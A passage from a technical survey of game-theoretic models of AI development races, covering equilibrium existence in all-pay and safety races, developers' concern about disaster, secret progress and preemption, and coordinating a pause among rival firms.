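With capabilities of 2 and 1 in place of the two values, the safety race has an ordered equilibrium at r = 0.8. Weak developers choose a score of 1, which leaves them with no safety. Strong developers randomise over scores between 1 and 1.8, so their safety ranges from 1 down to 0.2, and their expected payoff is 0.2. A strong developer that expects a strong rival still takes risks, but this lowers its payoff only when it wins.

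When values are affiliated, average payments in first-price and all-pay auctions are also no longer equal. Krishna and Morgan prove that, under their condition, the all-pay auction raises at least as much revenue as the first-price auction. With values of 2 and 1 and r = 0.6, a strong bidder pays 1.2 on average in the all-pay auction and 1.0 in the first-price auction. At r = 0.5, where values are independent, the same bidder pays 1.0 on average in both.

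### Affiliation with enmity below 1

When enmity is below 1 and capabilities are affiliated, a developer's own capability affects how safe it expects a winning rival to be. For identical developers, a short calculation, not in the papers above, settles whether the first-order solution is still an equilibrium. Let G(z | x) be the probability that every rival is less capable than z, given a developer's own capability x, and let g(z | x) be its density. If a developer with capability x uses the score meant for capability z, a small increase in z raises its payoff when

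(x − z + e · s(z)) · g(z | x) / G(z | x) > k′(z).

The first-order condition makes the two sides equal at z = x. As x rises, the bracket rises and, under affiliation, the ratio does not fall. The developer therefore gains by moving its score up towards k(x) and loses by going beyond it. The first-order solution is an equilibrium, and safety rises with capability at the rate 1 − e · s(x) · g(x | x)/G(x | x) until it reaches the cap. The modeller still has to check that developers at the cap don't want to cut safety, for which it is enough that e · g(x | x)/G(x | x) is at most 1.

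This check doesn't cover developers that differ. For them, the modeller would need Athey's condition to hold against every monotone strategy a rival could use, and the condition can fail. In a constructed example with enmity 0.2, a rival's success is worth 0.8 to a developer. The rival is either weak and reckless, with capability 0.3, safety 0.2 and a score of 0.1, or strong and careful, with capability 1.15, safety 1 and a score of 0.15. The developer could raise its score from 0.05, which always loses, to 0.2, which always wins.

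| Developer's capability | Gain against the reckless rival | Gain against the careful rival | Chance that the rival is reckless | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | −0.40 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | −0.30 | 0.3 | −0.11 |

Against either rival, extra capability makes the higher score more attractive. But the more capable developer is more likely to face a careful rival, and it would rather lose to a careful rival. Single crossing therefore fails, even though the rival's score rises with the rival's own capability, so Athey's theorem cannot guarantee a monotone equilibrium. One could still exist, since the rival may not choose the strategy assumed here.

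### A theorem that seems to cover affiliated all-pay races

He and colleagues claim that a perfect monotone equilibrium exists in all-pay auctions with affiliated types. Their assumptions do not limit how strongly the types are correlated. They assume that the value of winning is continuous, rises with the bidder's own type and does not fall as the other bidders' types rise. They also restrict how the value may depend on the bid. An ordinary private value meets all these requirements.

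The proof of this claim appears to have a gap. It first holds the rivals' types and bids fixed and shows that the gain from a higher bid does not fall as the bidder's own type rises. It then averages over the rivals' types and concludes that the expected gain does not fall either. This is right when types are independent, but when they are affiliated, a bidder with a higher type puts more weight on facing strong rivals, against whom the higher bid may still lose.

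The matching example shows that the gap matters, although this is a calculation and not a published correction. Dividing both values by 2 fits them to the paper's scale, and spreading each over a very narrow band gives the types a density. At r = 0.8 the types are then affiliated and every stated assumption holds. A monotone equilibrium would require each developer's strong types to spend at least as much as its weak types.

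1. The two developers' strong types must start at the same level of spending. If A's started lower than B's, all of B's strong types would spend above B's starting point. To keep both developers willing to spend across that range, A's strong types would have to put the same probability there, which is all they have. None would be left to spend less.
2. Below that common level, only weak types spend. On the original scale they fill the range from 0 to about 0.8.
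3. Strong types then lose about 0.4, as in the calculation above, and prefer to spend nothing.

So the game has no monotone equilibrium. The argument by He and colleagues does work for independent types. For first-price auctions with affiliated private values, Athey's theorem guarantees a monotone equilibrium. For an all-pay race with correlated capabilities, a modeller still needs Krishna and Morgan's condition or a direct check.

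### How developers spend once the order breaks

Rentschler and Turocy prove that every two-bidder all-pay auction with identical bidders and finitely many types has a symmetric equilibrium, even when the types are not affiliated or no ordered equilibrium exists. Their procedure for constructing it first finds which groups of types can spend in the same range, by checking whether some mix of those types would leave all of them indifferent across that range. Under Siegel's condition, only one type can spend in any given range.

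In the matching example at r = 0.8, weak and strong developers can share a range. Suppose that over a short stretch of spending, of length L, weak developers put probability w and strong developers put probability q. Both are indifferent across the stretch if

0.8w + 0.2q = L and 0.4w + 1.6q = L.

The solution has q = 2w/7. Weak developers put all their probability in this shared range, which therefore runs from 0 to 6/7. Strong developers put 2/7 of theirs there and spread the rest evenly between 6/7 and 2. When r is below 2/3, the same equations give a negative q, so the two types' ranges cannot overlap.

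| Match probability r | Weak developer's spending | Strong developer's spending | Strong developer's expected payoff | Weak developer's chance of beating a strong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 1.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 to 0.60 | 0.60 to 1.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 to 0.86 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0 to 0.94 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0.21 |

Once spending overlaps, a strong developer expects no benefit from its strength, because competition with other strong developers uses up the whole prize. Low spending also becomes a poor sign of weakness. At r = 0.8, a developer that spends less than 0.86 is strong with probability 2/9.

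Spending no longer always rises with capability here, but a pure equilibrium may still exist. As in the entry race, each developer can base its spending on a private number t, uniform between 0 and 1 and irrelevant to payoffs, instead of randomising. At r = 0.8, a weak developer can spend 6t/7. A strong developer can spend 3t if t is below 2/7 and 0.4 + 1.6t otherwise. These rules reproduce the probabilities above, so they form a pure equilibrium in which a strong developer with a low t spends less than a weak one with a high t. A modeller may therefore not need Krishna and Morgan's condition to get a pure equilibrium, but does need some substitute for it to predict that more capable developers spend more.

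With more types, the pattern can be much more complicated. Rentschler and Turocy find equilibria in which one type spends in two ranges separated by a gap. There may be several equilibria, with different payoffs for the same type, and the number of cases their procedure must search can grow quickly. The failure can also occur without strong correlation or accurate information. In one of their examples, values are uncorrelated, but the value of winning depends on who the opponent is.

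As long as a monotone equilibrium exists, correlation changes how much two developers spend but not who wins. Lu and Parreiras (2017) prove this for two bidders with continuous signals, holding each bidder's own signal distribution fixed. The bidders may differ, and each one's value for the prize may depend on the other's signal. The table fits this pattern up to r = 2/3, with average spending rising in proportion to r and the strong developer always beating the weak one. According to Rentschler and Turocy, a 2014 paper by Lu and Parreiras also computes a non-monotone equilibrium for values that are quadratic in the signals.

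### Measuring the correlation that matters

The correlation in Krishna and Morgan's condition is between what developers know privately, after they have taken all public information into account. Capabilities rising together over the years don't by themselves undermine the monotone equilibrium, because everyone can see a public trend and plan around it.

The correlation between two developers' capabilities over time can reveal little about the correlation that remains once both know the public trend. As a hypothetical example, suppose each developer's capability is the sum of a public trend, a hidden factor that affects both developers, and a part of its own, all independent. These have variances of 9, 0.5 and 0.5 in one industry, and 9, 0.1 and 0.9 in another. The correlation over time is 0.95 in the first industry and 0.91 in the second, which would be hard to tell apart in a short record.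 Once both developers know the trend, the correlation is 0.5 in the first and 0.1 in the second.

The scores of released models also arrive after the spending decisions they might explain. METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic went beyond released models but covered only one company, so it cannot show how Anthropic's private results relate to a rival's. Two laboratories could also have closely related hidden capabilities without knowing it, and then the relationship would not lead either to spend less. A modeller would learn more from developers' own forecasts of their rivals' progress, recorded before and after an important internal result. If a good result barely changes those forecasts, treating the developers' capabilities as independent is a reasonable approximation.

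Shared methods and shared staff may also call for different models. The uncertain value of a published method is a hidden common factor that correlates developers' private estimates. Engineers who change employers may tell the new employer what the old one can do. If this happens often enough in both directions, capabilities become nearly public, and the all-pay race approaches the version in which developers randomise even though they know each other's strength.

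## Head starts, increasing returns and concern for disaster

In the all-pay races so far, a more capable developer either valued winning more or got further with the same money. It may instead start ahead, because it already has a strong unreleased model or a large store of training data. Suppose that capability x is the score a developer has before it spends anything, and that reaching a higher score k costs C(k − x). With a prize of v for everyone, the payoff is

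v · H(k) − C(k − x).

A more capable developer then has more reason to raise its score only if the extra points cost it less. This requires C to be convex, so that each further point costs more than the last. The developer with the head start has added fewer points to reach any given score, so its next point costs less. If C is the square of the points added, moving from score 1 to score 2 costs 3 for a developer that starts at 0 and 1 for a developer that starts at 1. If C is the square root, so that spending has increasing returns, the same move costs 0.41 for the developer that starts at 0 and 1 for the developer that starts at 1, because the developer that started behind has already paid for its first and most expensive point.

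This derivation is not in the published race models, and neither are the calculations below that name no source.

With convex costs, the race has a monotone equilibrium. Suppose two developers have capabilities distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, the prize is 1, and adding t points to a score costs t². The first-order condition is 2t(1 + t′) = 1, where t′ is the derivative of t with respect to capability and t = 0 at capability 0. A developer with capability 0.1 adds 0.25 points, one with capability 0.5 adds 0.42 and one with capability 1 adds 0.47. With increasing returns, a solution to the corresponding condition would give each developer a lower payoff than nearby scores would, the same problem as in the first section.

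### When the developer behind jumps ahead

Suppose the prize is 2, cost is the square root of the points added, and the rival spends nothing. The rival's score is then its capability, which is uniform between 0 and 1. A developer that starts at capability x and raises its score to k has an expected payoff of 2k − √(k − x). This is convex in k, so the developer's best score is either x or 1.

| Capability | Payoff from spending nothing | Payoff from moving to 1 | Best score |
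|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.75 or 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.80 | 1.68 | 0.9 |

Developers with capability below 0.75 jump to the front, and those above it stay where they are. Reversing the order of capabilities doesn't restore monotonicity, because scores rise with capability above 0.75.

This race has no symmetric monotone equilibrium. Suppose it had one in which a developer with capability 0.3 scored 0.5. Developers with capabilities between 0.3 and 0.5 would then have to score at least 0.5. None would score more, because extra points cost them more than they cost the developer at 0.3, which chose not to score higher. They would therefore all score exactly 0.5, and each could beat the rest by scoring slightly more. The same argument rules out any equilibrium with spending, and the table shows that weak developers would spend if no one else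 did. If the prize were 1 or less, it would be an equilibrium for everyone to spend nothing.

A pure equilibrium still exists at a prize of 2 if scores come in discrete steps. Capabilities are independent and each developer's capability affects only that developer's payoff, so the older theorems for games with finitely many actions apply. But the modeller can no longer predict that more capable developers finish ahead.

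The result depends on how capability enters the cost. In the table below, φ turns spending b into points, and C is the inverse of φ. The last two columns give the cost of moving from score 2 to score 4 under increasing returns, with C(k) = √k.

| What capability does | Score | Cost of score k | Condition on C | Cost at capability 1 | Cost at capability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds to the score | x + φ(b) | C(k − x) | Convex | 0.73 | 1.41 |
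| Multiplies the result | x · φ(b) | C(k/x) | r · C′(r) never falls | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Multiplies spending | φ(xb) | C(k)/x | None | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The middle condition is much weaker than convexity, since every positive power of r satisfies it. It fails if total cost has a ceiling. With C(r) = r/(1 + r), for instance, moving from score 1 to score 2 costs 0.17 at capability 1 but only 0.09 at capability 0.25.

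A publicly known head start is easier to handle in a winner-pay race. Reny and Zamir note that their existence theorem for first-price auctions still holds when the rules favor some bidders by raising their effective bids.

### What is known about returns to scale

Tan (2026) observes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that training a leading model often costs more than $100 million, while producing another page of text with it costs close to nothing. These are increasing returns in serving customers, but a model of an AI race requires a different quantity, the cost of making the next improvement.

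Scaling laws give more direct evidence about the shape of costs. OpenAI researchers reported in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls as a power of training compute, so each further reduction of the same size takes more compute than the last. If the score is measured by prediction error, costs are convex. Fixed costs have the opposite effect, since a developer needs a data centre and a research team before it can make any progress. AI systems that speed up the research behind their successors would also have this opposite effect. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had accelerated 1.9 times is evidence of such a speed-up, but it doesn't establish whether the next point of score costs less than the last.

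The answer also depends on the units of the score. Suppose a private method makes each chip do the work of x chips, and the score is the logarithm of effective compute. Capability then adds ln x to the score, so it looks like a head start, but the cost of score k is exp(k − ln x), which is convex. The first question for a modeller is therefore whether a developer's private advantage multiplies its spending or only puts it ahead at the start, because increasing returns are a problem mainly in the second case.

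Emery-Xu and colleagues address a different kind of return when they acknowledge the objection that their winning rule has no diminishing returns. They answer that states will spend heavily anyway when a race matters enough, as the United States did when it gave NASA over 4% of the federal budget from 1964 to 1966. The objection does not affect equilibrium existence, because it concerns how score turns into victory, and the tests above put no restriction on H.

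Their safety race is a head-start model, since the score is k = x − s, but developers compete by giving up safety and only the winner bears the loss. If a safety effort of s gives a success probability S(s), the derivative of the payoff with respect to x is S′(x − k) · H(k). If safety effort has constant or diminishing returns, this derivative cannot fall as k rises. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume constant returns. Tan assumes that safety research of length τ succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−λτ), which has diminishing returns and would also pass the test.

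### Developers that fear disaster more

Developers may also differ in how much they fear a disaster. In the safety race, let d be a developer's private loss if anyone's technology causes one, and hold its capability fixed for now. Its payoff is

s · H(k) + (1 − e) · R(k) − d · (chance of disaster).

A slightly higher score changes the chance of disaster in two ways. The developer is less safe in every race it would have won anyway, which adds risk at the rate H. It also displaces rivals that would have won at that score. If such a rival's safety is s_w, this removes risk at the rate (s − s_w) · h. Greater concern therefore makes a higher score more attractive exactly when

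(s − s_w) · h > H.

The sign can change within one race. Suppose the developer has capability 1 and faces a reckless rival whose safety is always 0.2 and whose score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.8, so h is 1.25.

| Score | Own safety | Risk added (H) | Risk removed ((s − s_w) · h) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
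| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 |

A developer that cared only about preventing disaster would choose a score of 0.4, because with full safety it would lose the race to its reckless rival. This result makes precise the argument that a careful developer should stay in front, but also limits it. At a score of 0.4, the developer is still much safer than its rival, with a safety level of 0.6 against 0.2. Once the two are equally safe, beating the rival removes no risk and raising the score further only adds some, so a rival's recklessness cannot justify matching it.

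The payoff has increasing differences in neither direction here, because concern favours a higher score below 0.4 and a lower one above it. But single crossing holds if the modeller ranks developers from most to least concerned. Suppose a developer considers raising its score. Let ΔS be the change in the chance that the race ends safely, and let ΔW be the fall in the chance that a rival succeeds. The higher score is worthwhile if

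(1 + d) · ΔS + e · ΔW ≥ 0.

ΔW is never negative. If ΔS is positive, every developer wants the higher score. If ΔS is negative, only developers with low enough concern for disaster, d, want it. Raising d can therefore stop a developer from wanting the higher score, but can never make a developer start wanting it.

Dividing the payoff by 1 + d leads to the same conclusion, because it gives the ordinary safety race with enmity e/(1 + d). A developer that fears disaster therefore behaves like one that minds a rival's success less. In the example with enmity 1, the developer's best score is 0.4 + 0.1/(1 + d), which falls from 0.5 at d = 0 to 0.425 at d = 3. If types are independent and scores come in discrete steps, Athey's theorem for finitely many actions gives a pure equilibrium in which developers more concerned about disaster choose lower scores and more safety.

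### When staying in front costs only money

A concerned developer may race harder if a higher score costs money and leaves its safety unchanged. The term H then disappears from the condition, leaving (s − s_w) · h. Tan finds the corresponding term in a race to deploy first, where V is the value of a successful system, I the investment and D the loss from a disaster. The gain from deploying before a rival is

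s · V − I + D · (s − s_w).

Tan calls the last term the *saviour premium*. With I = 1 and both developers' safety at 0.8, deploying first is worthwhile if V exceeds 1.25, however large D is, because the rival would impose the same risk. If the developer believes the rival's safety is 0.7 and D is 5, the threshold falls to 0.625.

Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued for being at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk presented xAI as a corrective to its competitors. Two developers can each believe they are the safer one, in which case both have a premium even though at least one of them is wrong.

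For an all-pay race with fixed safety levels, the modeller can treat the value of winning, s · V + D · (s − s_w), as the developer's type. This combines concern about disaster and confidence in one's own safety into one number, provided the rival's expected safety is the same at every level of spending. More concerned developers spend more if they think they are safer than the rival, and less if they think they are less safe.

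The history of the atomic bomb shows how much beliefs about a rival matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. They also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become apparent. By then there was almost no prospect of a German bomb to pre-empt, so fear of disaster was a reason to slow down.

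### Democracies and autocracies

Emery-Xu and colleagues apply the case of private concern about disaster to democracies and autocracies. They expect democracies to try harder to avoid a disaster, because democracies take more care to limit casualties in war. In the model, how bad a state considers a disaster is independent of its capability and of how bad the other state considers one. They state in their eighth proposition that expected safety never falls as the average harm from a disaster rises, whether capabilities are unknown, private or public. They add that a democracy is less safe when it races an autocracy than when it races another democracy.

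If all states have the same concern, the proposition follows from their finding that lower enmity raises safety, because concern reduces enmity from e to e/(1 + d). An example with unequal concern shows how the democracy responds. It uses their winning rule with decisiveness 10, enmity 0.9, equal capabilities and no private information. A concerned state has d = 3, so in a disaster it would lose three times the value of the prize.

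| Pair of states | Safety of the first | Safety of the second | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither concerned | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Only the second concerned | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Both concerned | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

The concerned state more than halves its safety when its rival is unconcerned, so most of the benefit of concern depends on both states having it. A state can easily claim to be concerned, and it would want its rival to believe it, because a rival that expects more caution is itself more cautious. The model takes each state's concern as given and doesn't include such claims.

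### Several private signals

A developer may privately know its capability, its costs and its own concern. Having several signals causes no difficulty by itself. In the safety race, a higher score becomes more attractive as capability or enmity, e/(1 + d), rises. The theorem in *Isotone Equilibrium in Games of Incomplete Information* (McAdams, 2003) allows a type to have several components, so it covers this case if scores come in steps. Capability and concern may be correlated within one developer, as long as they are independent of its rivals' signals. If one developer is both more capable and more concerned than another, the theorem doesn't determine which scores higher.

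Problems arise when a signal contains information about rivals, as in Reny and Zamir's example with two signals, mentioned earlier. Three firms bid for a contract in a first-price auction. Firm 1 knows whether the contract is worth 6 or nothing to it. All three firms also see whether demand is high in the market where firms 2 and 3 compete. Firms 2 and 3 share a private signal z, which is equally likely to fall between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. They value the contract at z, or at 7 if demand is high and z is above 2. Each knows that the other's value is the same, so competition makes both bid exactly that value.

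When firm 1's value is 6, its expected payoffs are as follows.

| Firm 1's bid | Low demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

A bid of 3 beats every rival bid when demand is low. With high demand, half of the rival bids are at 7, out of reach, so firm 1 bids 1 to beat only the weak ones. Similarly, if a new chip helped only a developer's strongest rivals, the developer might stop trying to beat them and spend just enough to beat the others.

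The signals in the example satisfy the general definition of affiliation, but the rivals' bids do not. High demand raises bids between 2 and 3 to 7, which makes a bid between 2 and 3 less likely relative to one between 0 and 1. Reny and Zamir call the example "only suggestive" because some of its signals are discrete and others are perfectly correlated. They conjecture that smoother versions also lack a monotone equilibrium. The example's equilibrium is pure, and it would be monotone if firm 1's types were ordered from high demand to low.

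### Letting one signal outweigh another

Reny uses a more general ordering in the model of price competition described earlier. A higher marginal cost increases a firm's gain from raising its price, at or above some minimum rate. A higher demand signal can increase or reduce that gain, but only at a limited rate. Reny therefore ranks one firm above another only if its demand signal is at least as high and its cost is higher by enough to outweigh any effect of the difference in signals. Single crossing holds in this order. Two firms with the same demand signal are ranked by cost alone, so the firm with the higher cost never charges less.

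The method can rescue a race in which one signal carries news about rivals. Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 1 in a noisy race with decisiveness 4. Each has a private head start x and pays (k − x)² to reach score k. Head starts are independent. Each also sees a signal t between 0 and 1 that doesn't affect its own payoff but is correlated with the rival's signal t*, with joint density

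1 + (2t − 1)(2t* − 1).

The rival may use its signal, so a developer's best score can rise or fall with t. A rise of 0.1 in t changes the marginal benefit of score by at most 0.05, while a rise of 0.1 in x lowers the marginal cost of score by 0.2. An advantage in x of a quarter of the difference in t is therefore always enough to offset any fall in the best score caused by a higher t. If one developer ranks as a higher type than another only when its t is at least as high and it has at least this advantage in x, Reny's theorem gives a pure equilibrium. Among developers with the same t, scores rise with the head start. The theorem does not establish how scores vary with t.

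Squared costs matter here because they give the head start a minimum effect. With constant returns, the head start would have no minimum effect that could outweigh the other signal. Reny also warns against the shortcut of requiring strategies to be monotone in cost while letting them depend on the other signal in any way, because that set of strategies is too large for the fixed-point argument.

### Choosing effort and safety together

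Emery-Xu and colleagues fix each state's resources because they consider technology races too short for military budgets to grow much. They leave to later work a model in which states choose how much to spend on both capabilities and safety, and may stay out of the race. McAdams's theorem can cover much of this problem if the modeller chooses the right pair of actions.

Suppose a developer spends effort b, at a sunk cost of c · C(b), so that its score is k = x + b − s. Both x and c are private, and enmity is 1. If the actions are effort and safety, their cross-derivative is h − s · h′. The same expression caused trouble when safety was the action in the simpler race, and its sign again depends on what rivals do.

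If the actions are effort and score, safety is whatever remains, x + b − k, and the payoff is

(x + b − k) · H(k) − c · C(b).

Every condition now holds whatever strategies rivals use. Effort and score are complements, because extra effort makes a win safer and a higher score makes a win more likely. Higher capability raises the return to a higher score and leaves the return to effort unchanged, while a lower unit cost raises the net return to effort. No assumption about returns to scale is necessary, because effort adds to the score at a fixed rate and its cost doesn't depend on capability. With independent types and finitely many levels of effort and score, a monotone equilibrium exists in which developers with higher capability and lower costs choose at least as much effort and at least as high a score.

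The argument requires that full safety be unattainable. It is enough that capability and effort never add up to more than 1 and that scores are never negative. A negative score would be pointless because it could never win.

An explicit solution exists for two developers with capabilities uniform between 0 and 0.5 and a known cost of b² for effort b. At any score, a developer adds effort until the marginal cost, 2b, equals its chance of winning. In equilibrium, its effort, score and safety all equal its capability. Without effort, its safety would be half its capability. Effort lowers the risk of disaster from 0.83 to 0.67, but the developers are no better off because its cost offsets the whole gain.

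If unit costs are private too, no single number can summarise a developer. The table gives best replies to a rival that follows the rule just described.

| Capability | Unit cost | Score | Effort | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The first and third developers choose the same score and safety, but the first puts in twice as much effort. A model that assigned them the same type would wrongly predict equal effort.

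The argument fails if some developers can reach full safety, because extra capability can then replace effort. A developer strong enough to win with full safety has no reason to spend anything, while a weaker one still does. The argument also fails if developers' concern for disaster is private. A more concerned developer wants a lower score but also more effort, because effort makes a win safer. These aims conflict because effort and score are complements, so McAdams's conditions fail whether types are ordered by increasing or decreasing concern. In both cases, the older theorems still guarantee a pure equilibrium at enmity 1 if effort and scores come in steps and types are independent, but they don't show which developers spend more.

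## Races that unfold over time

The races described so far have a single round of decisions. Real developers act many times and watch one another, so a move can affect rivals' beliefs as well as the developer's own payoff. A capable developer may therefore avoid an action that would suit it in a one-shot race, because the action would reveal its strength.

In an invented example, developer A privately knows its capability x, which is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. A first decides whether to release an early system, which would earn it 0.1 + 0.4x. Its rival, B, sees whether A releases anything but cannot measure the system. B then expands if its expected value of x is more than 0.4. A later competes for a prize worth x to it, and wins with probability 0.9 if B has not expanded and 0.3 if B has.

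Taken alone, the release decision has single crossing, because more capable developers gain more from a release. But if B expands only when it sees a release, releasing lowers A's payoff in the later race by 0.6x, where x is A's capability. The net gain from releasing is then 0.1 − 0.2x, which is negative when x is above 0.5, so developers with capability above 0.5 prefer to hide it.

No equilibrium has a cut-off above which developers release and below which they hold back. If the cut-off were 0.8 or lower, B would expand only after a release, so the strongest developers would hold back. If it were higher, B would expand either way, so every developer would release. The remaining possibility is that all types release and B expands. This is an equilibrium only if B would also expand after seeing no release. Because all types release in this equilibrium, Bayes' rule does not determine what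 B would believe if a developer held back, and the modeller has to specify that belief. If B took holding back as a sign of weakness, the strongest developers would hold back, and this would not be an equilibrium. It is more reasonable here for B to take it as a sign of strength, because strong developers have the most to gain from holding back.

A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* specifies these beliefs along with each developer's plan. The plan must be best at every point in the game given the developer's beliefs, and the beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Jeffrey Mensch extended the monotone existence theorems to such equilibria in *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Games with Complementarities* (2020). His result is for games in which higher actions by some players make higher actions more attractive to others. Races often lack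 this property.

Signalling adds the further condition that rivals' response to apparent strength must not hurt capable developers so much more than weak ones that it reverses their ranking of the actions. The example does not meet this condition, because an extra 0.1 of capability adds 0.04 to A's revenue from a release but 0.06 to its loss from B's expansion. If B gave up when A looked strong, signalling would instead strengthen single crossing.

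### Secret progress and the fear of being beaten

The problem is easier when developers observe very little about one another. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two firms that improve an innovation in secret and decide when to patent it. The model can describe two AI developers deciding when to release a system. Improvements of random size arrive at random times and add up to a firm's state, x. Both firms start at zero and face the same odds, so their private information builds up during the race. Research has a running cost. The first firm to stop ends the race and gets a payoff u(x) that depends only on its own state. The other firm gets less than it would have got by stopping first.

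In the equilibrium that Hopenhayn and Squintani find, a firm stops once its state is above a threshold z(t), which falls over time. All it learns before the end is that its rival has not stopped yet. Progress never reverses and the threshold only falls, so a rival that is below the threshold now must have been below it all along. The earlier history therefore adds nothing, and the probability that the rival's state is at most y is

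F(t, y) / F(t, z(t)),

where F(t, y) is the probability that a firm's improvements up to time t add up to at most y. The difficulty with beliefs after impossible events does not arise. A rival may always have had no improvements at all, so its silence never has probability zero, and any other move ends the race.

An invented example shows how far the threshold can fall. Let stopping first in state x be worth 2 − exp(−x), and let a firm that comes second get 0.1 less than it would have earned by stopping first in the same state. Each firm makes an average of four improvements a year, and their sizes are exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.25. Research costs 0.1 a year, and the discount rate is 10%.

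A firm without a rival would stop at a state of 1.10. With a rival, the threshold starts at about 1.08, because the rival's first improvement has only a 1% chance of taking the rival that far. As time passes, a rival that is still in the race is increasingly likely to be just below the threshold, so the threshold falls towards 0.25, the best level if the rival were certain to stop after its next improvement. At 0.25, a year of improvements adds 0.62 to the value of stopping. The risk of coming second subtracts 0.40, research subtracts 0.10 and delaying the payoff subtracts 0.12, so the firm just breaks even by waiting.

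Hopenhayn and Squintani prove existence in three steps, without a fixed-point theorem:

1. They show that the best reply to any rival strategy is a threshold. Extra progress raises the payoff from stopping now by more than it raises the payoff from waiting, because a waiting firm gets the benefit later and u is concave. They also assume that progress is worth at least as much to the first firm as to the second.
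2. A firm exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between stopping and waiting, which gives a differential equation for z(t). The belief formula is valid only if the threshold keeps falling, so they need a solution that does so for ever. They construct solutions that fall until some date T, then let T go to infinity.
3. They check that the value of staying in the race changes smoothly over time, as the derivation of the equation assumed.

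The first step of the proof is a form of single crossing between stopping and waiting that holds whatever the rival does. A firm with more progress therefore stops whenever a firm with less progress would. The proof covers equilibria in which both firms use the same rule, and it does not establish that there is only one such equilibrium.

The race ends sooner if each firm can see the other's progress. A firm that sees its rival about to stop wants to stop just before it. The rival anticipates this and wants to stop earlier still, and the same reasoning repeats at lower and lower states. In the example, every equilibrium with public progress ends by the time the two states add up to 0.50, an average of 0.25 each. With secret progress, the threshold approaches 0.25 only in the long run. Two firms that shared their payoffs would wait longest. If their states were equal, they would wait until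 both reached about 1.12.

The public race also has many equilibria. If one firm intends to stop at a given pair of states, the other does best to stop there too, even if both would rather continue. Hopenhayn and Squintani's comparison still holds, because it applies even to the equilibrium in which the race lasts longest.

Secrecy therefore delays release in this model, whereas in the one-shot safety races it could raise or lower the risk. The model does not include disasters, so a later release means a better product but not necessarily a safer one. A larger reward for releasing does not always bring the date forward, because it raises both the value of the current version and the value of waiting for a better one. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that the second effect is larger when research is expensive compared with the final cost of developing the product.

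*Potential competition in preemption games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012) treats even a rival's existence as private information. Two potential competitors enter at secret random times, and each discovers the other only when one of them moves and ends the game. Every perfect Bayesian equilibrium gives the same distribution of moving times, so a modeller can predict timing without choosing among equilibria. The model would suit a race in which a developer does not know whether anyone else has started a similar project.

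### Stopping when a rival may not

Developers may also watch for a rival to stop developing altogether. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if their competitors paused too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, ask why such restraint is hard to coordinate. In their model, each of two firms advances at the same fixed speed until it stops for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. As long as either firm continues, both risk a disaster that would end their profits.

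The paper's "single-crossing" assumption differs from Athey's condition. It concerns one firm's incentive to stop as time passes. With the rival's technology held fixed, the proportional gain in profit from continuing, minus the disaster rate, must fall as the firm advances, so once stopping becomes worthwhile, it stays worthwhile. The assumption doesn't compare a more capable firm with a less capable one, so it cannot show that strategies are monotone in capability.

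A pure equilibrium exists when each firm immediately sees the other stop. Fudenberg and Koh construct one in which a designated firm stops first, at the date it prefers given how the other will respond. In every equilibrium, both firms stop no later than the point where a firm would stop if its rival's technology were frozen at the same level.

The paper then adds two kinds of private information. First, a firm learns whether and when its rival stopped only after a random delay. An equilibrium still exists for any average delay, provided the stopping point just described is finite and firms may choose their stopping dates at random. If the average delay is long enough, there is also an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops. In the paper's main numerical example, this requires an average delay of more than 15 units of time.

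Second, a firm may be irrational and never stop, whatever its rival does. A firm's type is therefore either rational or irrational. Fudenberg and Koh's example has a disaster rate of 1 and a discount rate of 0.1 per unit of time. The table shows the results of their formulas for an average delay of 2, with payoffs as multiples of the firm's current profit flow.

| Firm's plan | Payoff if the rival is rational | Payoff if the rival never stops |
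|---|---|---|
| Race for ever against a rival that also races | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Stop first and hope the rival follows | 3.24 | 0.74 |
| Stop at the same time as a rational rival | 10.00 | 0.74 |
| Keep racing until it learns that the rival has stopped | 5.45 | 1.18 |

Stopping first is better than racing for ever if the rival is rational with a probability above 17%. If rational firms are meant to stop together, doing so is better than waiting for proof if the probability is above 9%. These two figures separate three zones of trust:

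- **Low trust, below 9%:** in every equilibrium neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- **Medium trust, from 9% to 17%:** it is an equilibrium for rational firms to stop at once, and it is also an equilibrium for nobody ever to stop.
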